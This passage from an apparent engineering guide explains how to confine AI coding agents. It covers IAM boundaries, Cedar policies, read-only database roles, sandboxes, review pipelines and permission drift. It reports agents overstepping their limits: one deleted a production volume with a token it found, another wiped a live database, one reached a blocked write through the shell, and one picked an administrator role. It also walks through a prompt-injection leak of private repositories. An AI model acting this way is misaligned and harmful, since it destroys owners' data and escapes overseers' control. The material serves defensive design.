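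María writes a policy called XCompanyBoundaries, which limits what any new user can do. She lets Zhang create users and assign their permissions only if each user has XCompanyBoundaries as a boundary. She also gives Zhang his own boundary. His identity policy allows every action in IAM, AWS's service for managing identities, but his boundary allows only some, so he can use only those.

Zhang tries to create a user for Nikhil with full access to IAM and read access to storage, but forgets to set the permissions boundary, so AWS rejects the request. Zhang selects the boundary, tries again and succeeds. Nikhil can now change his own password, but he can't create another user or edit his policies, even though his identity policy gives him full access to IAM. María doesn't need to check the permissions Zhang chose, because the boundary blocks any that exceed it.

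If Zhang could edit XCompanyBoundaries, he could rewrite it to allow everything, and every new user would still satisfy María's condition but have no limit. If he could remove boundaries, he could create Nikhil's user correctly and then remove its boundary, or remove his own. María therefore adds two explicit denials to Zhang's boundary. One stops him from changing or deleting the policies that serve as boundaries for himself and the new users, and the other stops him from removing a boundary from anyone.

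Zhang still has more power than his own permissions suggest. As AWS points out, he can create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself, so María is effectively trusting him with that storage. He can also reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María, whom the policy excludes by name. If the company had a second administrator whom María forgot to exclude, Zhang could create a key for that person's account and act as an administrator.

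At the retailer, the platform team could take María's part and the data team could take Zhang's. The data team could then create a role for each new agent without waiting, as long as the role carried the platform team's boundary. The sales-report agent should have neither part, because its job doesn't require it to create identities.

### When a resource grants access directly

The intersection rule has an exception for AWS resources, such as storage buckets and stored secrets, that have their own policies listing who may use them. When the user and the resource belong to the same account, a grant in the resource's policy can allow an action by itself, even if the user's boundary doesn't include it.

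In AWS's example, Nikhil's boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys, so it denies him access only implicitly. If someone edits the policy on a secret to let Nikhil read it, he can read it despite the boundary. If someone adds him to the policy on the log bucket, AWS still refuses him, because his boundary explicitly denies access to that bucket. This is because AWS first looks for an explicit denial in every policy that applies, and if it finds one, it refuses the request without considering any grants (AWS, 2025).

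The exception depends on whom the resource's policy names. The boundary's implicit denial limits a grant to a role, but not a grant to a user or to a role session, which is one temporary use of a role. An agent on AWS normally works in a role session, so the implicit denial limits the access a bucket policy grants to the agent's role, but not the access it grants to a particular session. AWS also documents that the implicit denial doesn't limit a grant from a policy that admits everyone and then uses a condition to restrict access to one role, even though this looks like a grant to the role.

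If R stands for the permissions that resources grant directly to the agent's session, the rule for resources in the same account becomes:

effective permissions = (((identity policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy) ∪ R) ∩ organization policy) − explicit denials

The sign ∪ means union, the actions that appear in either set. According to AWS, organization policies also limit what a resource's policy can grant, so the formula applies the organization policy to R, but not the boundary or the session policy.

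The retailer's most dangerous resource may be a secret containing the password of a database account with write access. If someone lets the agent's session read that secret, the agent can log in as that account. The database then correctly applies that account's permissions, even though nobody has changed the agent's role or boundary.

The platform team can close this path by adding an explicit denial to the boundary. The denial should cover every secret except the few the agent needs, so that it also applies to secrets created later.

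### A short policy in Cedar

IAM's policy format is one way to write these limits. Another is Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed and that AgentCore Gateway and Redpanda both use for agents. A Cedar policy for the retailer's query tool might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SalesDb__run_query",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"report-gateway"
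) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "report-agent" &&
  context.input.rowLimit <= 500
};
```

The policy lets the report agent use the query tool through one gateway if it asks for no more than 500 rows. A real policy would give the gateway's full AWS identifier. The first part specifies who may do what and where, and the part after "when" adds conditions. The agent's name comes from its signed token, while the model supplies the number of rows requested.

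A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses a request if any "forbid" policy matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one "permit" policy matches, and refuses it if none does. The order of the policies doesn't matter. A matching "forbid" therefore overrides any number of permits, like an explicit denial in IAM.

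The engine enforces the policy as written, even if the author meant something else. In the same AWS guide, the stated aim is to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy allows only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A mistake that allowed too much would be harder to notice.

Cedar leaves out loops and some other features of ordinary programming languages, so software can prove whether a new version of a policy allows more than the old one. In an example from AWS, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An engineer changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The exception now covers fewer orders, even though the added condition looks stricter, and an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old policy would have refused. The analysis reports the new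 version as more permissive.

Redpanda enforces its "Agent capability ceiling" with a built-in "forbid" policy that customers can't edit. The policy stops every agent from creating or revoking credentials, changing API keys or lifting an emergency stop, even if another policy permits it. However, Redpanda's description of the ceiling doesn't mention editing access policies, and its "Full access" template includes permission to edit them. An agent with that template could apparently grant itself any permission the ceiling doesn't block. A team can guard against this by choosing a narrower template or adding its own rule against policy changes by agents.

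Redpanda also warns that a policy change takes time to reach the systems that enforce it, so a saved change may not have taken effect yet. If the platform team withdraws a permission in an emergency, it should test that the platform refuses the agent's next call before assuming the agent has lost access.

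## What does read-only access to production prevent, and what does it leave open?

On the night one shop sends its amounts in pounds, the only evidence of the problem is a few hundred rows in the live order table. The job's code is correct as written, and its tests still pass. On other nights, the evidence may be in the logs, which show what the job did before it stopped, or in the metrics, which are measurements such as free disk space and the time each query takes. A copy of production made last week would show no problem.

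An agent with read-only access to production can't delete orders, overwrite a correct amount, empty a table or rename a column. With this limit in place, the command that wiped the executives' records at Replit would have returned an error. The agent can still reveal what it reads and slow down the live system. A careless setup may also leave it able to write.

### Building a read-only role

In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the account that a program logs in with is called a role. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that a new table is closed to everyone except its owner and the superusers, administrators who bypass permission checks. Other roles get only what someone grants them, and reading, adding, changing, deleting and emptying are separate permissions. The retailer's platform team could set up the agent's role like this:

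```
CREATE ROLE report_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE sales TO report_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO report_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders, shop.job_log TO report_agent;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, country) ON shop.customers TO report_agent;
```

SELECT is the permission to read. The second and third lines let the role connect and look up objects in "shop", a named group of tables. The agent can then read two whole tables and two columns of the customer table. The database refuses any query for every column of the customer table, so the team should tell the agent which columns it may use.

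Ownership can undo the limits of read-only access. A table's owner can alter or delete it, and nobody can revoke that right separately. Owners who give up their own write permission can also grant it back to themselves. A role inherits what its group owns, which is why Agno's *Safe data access*, a guide from a maker of agent software, warns against letting an agent own source tables or inherit ownership of them. This mistake is easy to make, because an agent that logs in with the nightly job's account owns every table the job has created.

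PostgreSQL can also make a transaction (a group of commands that succeed or fail together) read-only. A team can make this the default for a role, but PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* notes that a single command overrides the default for an individual transaction. An agent that writes its own database commands can send that command. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter setting in Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL. Once an administrator sets it to "locked", nobody can switch it off for the rest of the session.

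### When only the tool is read-only

Some tools are designed to keep access read-only by inspecting the agent's commands before passing them to the database. AWS publishes one for PostgreSQL, and in September 2026 it disclosed two ways around the inspection. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, which allowed specially written commands to change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a form of the copy command that could run programs on the database's machine while the tool was in read-only mode. In both cases, an attacker only had to place text in material that a legitimate user's session would process.

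The second flaw did harm only if the tool logged in as a superuser or with a role allowed to run programs, so the same command would have failed from a role like the one above. AWS fixed both flaws in a new version, but it still describes a dedicated role with minimal permissions as "the strongest control", because the database enforces the limit whatever command it receives. The tool's list of forbidden inputs also violated the principle of fail-safe defaults.

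A tool setting can also use the database's own enforcement. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, lets users add "read_only=true" to the web address of its agent tool. The tool then runs every query as a read-only database user, and Supabase disables the other tools that make changes. This is much better than filtering text, but anyone who can edit the address can presumably remove the setting. For some connection methods, Supabase requires the administrator to grant write access on every available scope, so the credential has broader access than the read-only setting allows. At the retailer, the platform team should keep both the address and the credential where the agent can't edit them.

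### What a reader can still do

An agent with read-only access can still read credentials that grant write permission, such as a password in a configuration table or a token pasted into an old script. On the blog of the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab describes an agent that found a stored token and used it to delete a production database. Restricting file permissions doesn't always protect credentials from an agent. Exasol's *Security and guardrails*, a database vendor's guide, warns that the settings file for its agent tool contains plaintext credentials and tells users to make the file readable only by their own account, but an agent running under that account can still read it. The remedy is to keep secret values out of every table, file and log the agent can read, and have a separate program supply them when a connection opens.

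Personal data needs different treatment because the agent may need part of it. Philogene (2026), in *How to Run Claude Code and Cursor Agents Against Real Infrastructure*, points out that whatever an agent reads from a live database enters the model's input, the agent's logs and the test data it writes to disk. A customer's address could therefore end up in the development workspace, where more people can see it. Withholding columns, as the role above does, prevents this for names and addresses. If the agent has to match customers across tables, the platform team can give it access only to a masked view, a stored query that replaces each name with a code. Neither measure covers the job's logs. If the job writes a customer's email address into an error message, the agent will read it there unless someone changes the job or filters the log.

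A query can also do harm by slowing the database for other users. To find one mismatch, an agent might compare every order with every customer while shoppers are trying to pay. Teams usually handle this by running the agent's queries on a replica, which takes the load off the live database. Replicas run slightly behind, which hardly matters when investigating a job that failed hours ago, but a replica won't show why the live database is slow now. Time limits help too, although PostgreSQL's standard limit is another setting that a session can change for itself. A firmer limit has to come from outside the session, such as a program that cancels any of the agent's queries after 30 seconds. Limiting the number of rows returned may not reduce the load much, since the database may have to sort the whole table to find the first 50.

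A read can also change data, because a SELECT command can call a function, a piece of code stored in the database. PostgreSQL lets every role call new functions by default, though it doesn't give every role access to new tables. Suppose the retailer's accountants have a function called close_month. Normally it would run with the agent's permissions and fail when it tried to update anything. But if its author marked it SECURITY DEFINER, it runs with its owner's permissions, and the agent can close the month by running a SELECT. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends withdrawing the general permission to call such functions and granting it only to the users who need it. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* also warns that functions and triggers let one user plant code that others, including the agent, could run unintentionally.

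A standard PostgreSQL replica closes most of this gap because it rejects changes to its data regardless of a function's permissions. Google Cloud's read-only sessions also block built-in functions with other side effects, such as one that disconnects another user. They block customer-written functions in PostgreSQL's procedural languages too, so an administrator has to re-allow some harmless ones.

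The last gap is a second route to the same data. *A safe way to let coding agents interact with your database* demonstrates this with GetPochi's own coding agent. The agent had a tool that could only list recent orders, through a role with only SELECT permission. When asked to mark an order as refunded, it searched the project for database code, wrote a short program and ran it from the shell, which changed the order. The read-only role couldn't have made that update, so the program presumably used another credential that the agent had found. GetPochi responded by disabling the shell and by revoking write permissions, but the role had never had write permissions, so only disabling the shell can have made a difference. The retailer's agent needs a shell to test its fixes, so its shell has to run where there are no production credentials and no network path to the live database.

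### How private reading becomes a public leak

Read access is most dangerous when the agent can also publish what it reads. In July 2026, *GitLost* (Levi) reported this combination in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an AI agent respond to events in a code repository. A company might use it to answer issues, the public messages in which users report faults.

Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, examined a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After GitHub's automation assigned it, the agent fetched one file from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted the contents of both in a public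 comment. The attacker needed no account in the organization and no programming skill. GitHub had guardrails against this outcome, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

The report shows that every step can stay within the agent's permissions, but the team used its own test repositories, so it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a company's code this way. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the same configuration. A workflow without access to private repositories would have had nothing private to leak. *GitInject* (2026), a study of similar attacks on automated software pipelines, uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Microsoft (2026) likewise advises treating workflows that read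 untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if they can also reach secrets, files or outside channels.

Taking away any one of the three stops this kind of leak. The GitHub agent could lose its access to private repositories, or send its replies to a person instead of posting them. At the retailer, the agent has to read orders, and customers can type anything into the delivery notes, so two of the three are already present. The platform team therefore has to control where the agent can send data. The agent's proposed fix should go to a private repository, and its network connection should reach only the addresses its work requires. Even fetching a web page can leak data, because an agent can put a customer's details into the address it requests.

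Data can also leak without an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow Labs found images from the work of developers at more than 300 organizations. The developers had asked their agents to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts images for code reviews only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories. One screenshot showed a utility company's billing records. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where a company's security team may not look. Read-only access to the billing system would not have prevented this, because the agents changed nothing there.

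### Services that offer no read-only credential

Read-only access is possible only if the platform can separate reading from writing. Databases and the large cloud providers can, but many services that companies use to run their websites can't. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, dimau asked for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't delete production data, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. The hosting company Vercel lets customers limit a token to one project, but the token can both read and write there. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the Hacker News forum, NBenkovich complained that the choice for an agent that needs only logs is often "full token or nothing". Another user replied that the choice of services might be at fault, since companies that keep their systems on a large cloud platform rarely have the problem.

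A service may offer read-only access through something other than its ordinary tokens. Vercel's *Permissions and Access* lists separate read and write permissions for integrations (add-ons that customers install), and Vercel makes its own agent read-only by default. Railway limits an outside application to the access level it requested when the user signed in, so a team could check whether one of those levels excludes writing.

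DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* describes a read-only token that automatically covers any new functions the hosting company adds, so an agent that holds it may be able to read more next year than it can today. A custom token, which is limited to named kinds of resources, doesn't gain access this way.

If a service offers only full tokens, the retailer can put one in a gateway that the agent can't read, and let the agent ask the gateway for logs and nothing else. The gateway has to examine the content of each request, because requests to read and to delete may go to the same address. They normally do in GraphQL, the query language that Railway's programming interface uses. Offering one fixed operation, such as "fetch last night's log", is safer than trying to filter requests the agent writes. The service will still accept anything sent with that token, so the gateway is the only limit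 on what the agent can do. To avoid depending on the gateway, a company can have the service export its logs to a database and give the agent a read-only role there.

### Should the agent see production at all?

Philogene rejects read-only access as a compromise. In his design, the agent never holds any production credential. For each task, it gets a temporary environment with real cloud services, made-up or masked data and a credential that expires within about an hour. The platform destroys the environment when the task ends. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to obey instructions inside them and using other models to detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it, and Supabase now advises against ever connecting an agent directly to production data.

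Philogene runs Qovery, whose product creates temporary environments, and Supabase offers development copies of its customers' databases, so both companies have a commercial interest here, though that doesn't make them wrong. Philogene writes that read access alone is enough to leak data, and cites an attack on Supabase's tool by the security company General Analysis. That attack is weaker evidence than he suggests. By Supabase's account, it made the agent write the stolen data into a text field that the attacker could see, which a read-only database user couldn't have done. The GitHub finding supports his argument better, because the agent needed only to read the private files and post a comment.

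The two approaches also let an agent find different faults:

| Cause of the failure | Read-only access to production | Temporary environment with copied or masked data |
|---|---|---|
| A bug that any order triggers | The agent finds it in the code and logs | The agent finds it and can run the corrected code |
| One shop's amounts in the wrong currency | The agent finds the rows | The agent finds them only if the copy includes last night's orders and masking kept the amounts |
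| An unusual character in a customer's name | The agent finds it if it may read names | Masking probably removes it, and the job then succeeds |
| A full disk, or a query stuck behind another | The agent sees it in the live metrics | The fault probably doesn't occur there |
| A fix that lacks a permission in a cloud service | The agent may miss it, since it can't run the fix | The agent can find it if the settings match production |

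Masking can hinder diagnosis because it may replace the detail that broke the job. A temporary environment is better for testing a repair. Philogene observes that local imitations of cloud services often omit permission conditions and connection limits, so a fix can pass every local test and then fail against the real service.

The retailer can already test repairs in its development workspace, so it only has to decide whether the agent should see live data too. Philogene and Supabase don't measure how often an agent would need live data. The answer can differ from table to table. Metrics seldom contain anything personal, and the order table is a modest risk if it has no names or addresses and the agent can't send data out. Payroll and stored secrets are riskier, and the sales report doesn't need them.

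For the customer table, the platform team could use a fixed program that copies the rows behind a failure into the workspace with the names masked. The agent could then diagnose most faults without connecting to that table. But if an unusual character in a name stops the job, the masked rows would run without an error, and an engineer with access to the original rows would have to investigate the failure.

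## How are write tools confined to a development workspace?

After tracing the failed sales report to the shop that sent its amounts in pounds, the agent has to change the job's code to convert them. It edits files, runs the job on test data and perhaps rebuilds a few tables if the first attempt fails. It needs to do this freely, because if an engineer had to approve every test run, the agent would save her little work. The retailer can allow this only if nothing the agent can change or destroy in its workspace belongs to production.

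### What has to be separate

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. It recommends running such code on isolated machines, using separate environments for work that must not share data, and allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses.

Putting the workspace in its own cloud account (called a project on some platforms) gives the widest separation. An account holds servers, storage and identities, and an identity in the workspace account normally can't access anything in the production account until someone on the production side allows it. If the workspace and production share an account, a single overly broad policy can cover both.

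The agent also needs two credentials, one for writing in the workspace and one for reading production data. The retailer should keep the production credential with the query tool, so that no program the agent writes can use that credential. The tool runs outside the workspace and returns only rows.

Shared storage can defeat these limits, as Replit's single database did. Smaller cases are easier to miss, such as a live job and a test job that read exchange rates from the same folder. If the agent changes a rate there to test its fix, the next live report will use the changed rate, even though the agent wrote only where it had permission. The workspace needs its own copy of everything the job reads. A program on the production side should send those copies, so that the workspace needs no credential to fetch them.

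### File and network limits in Claude Code

Claude Code can run its shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic, it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so the agent can't get around them by putting a forbidden operation in a script.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can also read almost the whole disk by default, including files that contain credentials. Users can block reading outside the project or hide particular files.

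They can also mask a token. The command then receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) inserts the real token when the request leaves for an approved address. The agent's code can't leak the token because it never holds it, but the code can still do anything the token permits at that address.

Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks the host name of each connection against a list of allowed hosts. The list starts empty, and a new host needs approval from the user or, in one mode, from a second model. An administrator can lock the list instead. Because the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, Anthropic warns that allowing a broad host such as github.com can let data out. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect. This keeps a script from reaching the live order table, but it also blocks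 access to a test database on another machine.

The sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside, the agent may ask to run it again outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves the second attempt. An administrator can close these gaps, and block reading outside the project, with the following settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
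    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  },
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  }
}
```

Developers can't override these on-off settings, but they can add entries to some of the sandbox's lists. One list names commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic provides no setting that lets only administrators change it. The data team could therefore widen the agent's access on an engineer's laptop on its own, which the retailer's design is meant to prevent. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own file-editing tools and the local programs that provide MCP tools run outside it.

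Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone for unattended work. It recommends running the whole agent program in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same limits to everything. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it has its own operating system. A container definition that a team shares through its code repository is only "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", since developers can still start Claude Code outside the container.

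The retailer's agent works at night, when nobody can answer a prompt, so the platform team should run it in a virtual machine inside the workspace's own account, where the data team can't change the machine's settings. Anthropic's hosted sessions work similarly. They also keep the user's GitHub token outside the machine and give the agent a narrower credential for the repository. OpenAI's published rules for its own use of Codex, its coding agent, allow only two sandbox modes, one for reading and one for writing in the workspace, and require approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

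### How the fix reaches production

The corrected job is useful only once it runs in production, where the agent can't put it. The retailer moves it there in five steps:

1. The agent writes the currency conversion on a branch, a line of changes that the live job doesn't use. It runs the new version on copies of the rows that caused the failure.
2. It opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version of the code. The deployment pipeline, which tests and releases new code, runs the team's tests.
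3. An engineer on the data team reads the change and approves it.
4. The repository merges the change into the main branch. This branch is protected, so the repository rejects direct changes and accepts a merge only after the tests pass and someone other than the author approves.
5. The pipeline installs the new version, using a deployment identity whose credential neither the agent nor the data team can read.

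The agent never writes to production in this sequence, but its code runs there. The nightly job has its own database account, and if that account can change the order table, so can any code the agent gets into the job. For example, the agent's fix might convert each amount to euros and save the result to the table. The database would have rejected that update from the agent but accepts it from the job. The agent may have meant no harm, since storing the corrected amount seems reasonable, but if the job runs twice, it may convert the same amounts twice.

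The deployment pipeline is thus an indirect write path, and the protected branch and the review are part of the permission boundary. At the hosting company Railway, for example, administrators can restrict an environment so that other members can't see its settings, logs or metrics. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), those members can still trigger a deployment by pushing code. If a service deploys every push automatically, anyone who can push to its branch can change production. Railway (2026) has since given every service connected to GitHub an explicit switch for automatic deployment.

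Claude Code's sandbox has the same problem on one machine. A command could write a file inside the project that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files and the scripts that git runs automatically, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. This wouldn't work for a code repository, because all the code in it is meant to run elsewhere later.

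Review also has to come before anything runs with production permissions. The pipeline tests a pull request before anyone has read it, and the agent may have written the tests. If the test machine holds a production credential, the agent can use it without approval. The file that defines the pipeline's steps is often in the same repository, so the platform team should approve changes to it. The repository should also cancel an approval if the agent later changes the branch. Otherwise the agent could get a harmless change approved and then replace it.

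A reviewer may still miss the line that saves the converted amounts, so the platform team can also limit the job's own permissions. The sales report only has to read orders and write to a report table. Its account doesn't need permission to change orders. Without that permission, the bad line would fail with an error on its first night in production and leave the order table unchanged.

### The PocketOS deletion

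On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab's post gives Railway's account.

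Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes before release, when it found a credential mismatch. Without asking, it decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

The agent needed a Railway token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for his services. The token could also delete volumes, and Crane writes that Railway did not warn him of this when he created it.

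The agent then sent one request to Railway's programming interface (API) containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation. It was the production volume, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, as in the Replit case, but both companies' accounts agree on the token and the request. The agent also quoted one of its rules, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't forbid it.

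Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that a token can cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

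A narrower token might not have saved the database. It would probably have had to cover production, because custom domains usually point to the live service. Abdelwahab also mentions no project token limited to particular operations, so Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have created an ordinary token limited to managing domains.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane says they were deleted along with the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The newest copy Crane could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings had disappeared, and Crane spent the day helping rental companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars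 and emails.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. By then, PocketOS had gone about two days without its recent records.

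At almost every step, a limit outside the model could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Step | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | None outside the model; the rules against destructive actions were conventions |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A workspace that holds only the task's files and no production credentials |
| The token permits more than domain changes | A token limited to domain changes |
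| The request reaches Railway | A network list without Railway's address, or a gateway that refuses "volumeDelete" |
| Railway deletes the volume immediately | Approval by a second person, or a delay during which the owner can undo the deletion |
| The customer's backups disappear too | Backups in an account that the token can't reach |

A network list would have worked only if the staging task didn't need Railway's API. Otherwise, a gateway would have had to examine the content of each request.

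Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement because an agent can type it too. An approval sent to a person's phone is better, as long as the agent can't read the message. A customer's most dependable remedy is to keep the production token where the agent can't access it, because that works whatever the provider's API allows.

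### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions, but only in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. If a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours before erasing it, which is called soft deletion. The API had no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that this was documented.

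After the PocketOS case, Railway applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. With this delay, Crane could probably have restored the database himself that Friday afternoon. A service may still go down when its volume disappears, but the owner has time to restore it. A team should also check whether the token that deletes a volume can end the delay early.

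If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, the two-day recovery window has closed, and the data is gone. Someone also has to know how to restore the volume. In July 2026, a Railway customer described a failed attempt in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). The customer had accidentally deleted a development volume, then attached it to a service again. Railway listed the volume as ready but still scheduled for deletion, and the customer couldn't open the files.

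Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent therefore can't go rogue. The PocketOS case doesn't support that claim, because the agent called the API directly with a token it had found and could have done the same even with a safer set of tools installed.

### A live database in place of a test one

In July 2026, a developer lost a live database to an agent that didn't need a stolen token. *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, quotes the opening of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer decided to try Claude Code and lost the entire database within ten minutes. The other details come from Antipov's (2026) summary of the post, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

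The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, which manages database structure through files called migrations, each of which records one change. It ran the "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of the structure.

To make the comparison, Prisma replays the migrations in a shadow database, which it clears first. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

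A person asked to approve this command could easily have let it through, because "diff" sounds like a command that only reads. The damage came from one address in its arguments. A read-only database role would have prevented it. So would a workspace with no route to the live database, because Prisma would have failed to connect when the agent supplied the wrong address.

Prisma says it built version 8 to remove the dangerous commands instead of adding sterner warnings about them. That should prevent some accidents, though an agent with permission to drop tables can still do so through another tool. The same confusion also occurs with other tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code erased the live environment of a course website run by engineer Alexey Grigorev, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system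 as safe to delete.

Railway's 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume, so it wouldn't help if a command emptied the tables inside one. To recover from that, the retailer needs backups made before the mistake, stored in a third account where the agent, the nightly job and the deployment identity have no permission to delete anything. It should also practise restoring them.

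## Why do an agent's permissions widen as trust grows?

The retailer's agent starts with read access to a few production tables and write access to a workspace. A year later it may have much more access, though nobody decided that it should. Permission drift is the gradual growth of an agent's permissions beyond what its task needs or what someone first approved. Each small change has a sensible reason, often partly that the agent has behaved well so far.

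The retailer's design slows this down but doesn't stop it. The data team has to ask the platform team to widen the permissions, and the platform team may find it awkward to refuse when the agent has never caused trouble.

### How a narrow role grows

Many permissions are granted in response to an error message. Suppose a job fails one night because of an exchange-rate table, and the database denies the agent access when it tries to read the table. The quickest fix is to grant access to that table, or to the whole group of tables around it to avoid a second request later. AWS lists a common mistake in which a team expands permissions after an access error without checking whether the agent had a legitimate reason for the access, and never revokes them. Sometimes the database was right to deny access. If a planted instruction had sent the agent to the payroll tables, an engineer who granted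 access to clear the error would be helping the attacker.

Agents that set up access for others can grant more than was requested, as a hurried engineer might. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it.

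In July 2026, Microsoft described how a change in an agent's job can widen its role. A team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the work seems to involve only reading. Later the work expands from finding faults to fixing them, so the agent needs write access too. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this a common pattern but doesn't name a company or count cases.

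The sales-report agent could easily follow the same pattern. An engineer who has released the same currency fix five times will ask why the agent can't correct the rows itself. The obvious grant is permission to change the order table, though the repair needs only one column, in one shop's rows, on one night. The agent's original role already lets it read every shop's orders, which worried nobody. If the team simply adds "write" to the same list of tables, the agent can now change every shop's orders too.

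Pilot projects often start with broad permissions because nobody yet knows what the agent will need. Microsoft warns against giving a pilot an owner or administrator role to get it started and then leaving that role in place after the pilot succeeds. Failed pilots can also leave access behind. In *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey release from Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. Cequence says many of them had real credentials that nobody removed.

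Temporary access can last just as long. If the platform team lets the agent write to a production table "until Monday" but the platform doesn't end the grant automatically, the deadline is only a convention, and someone has to remember to remove the access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) covers a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, in which 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

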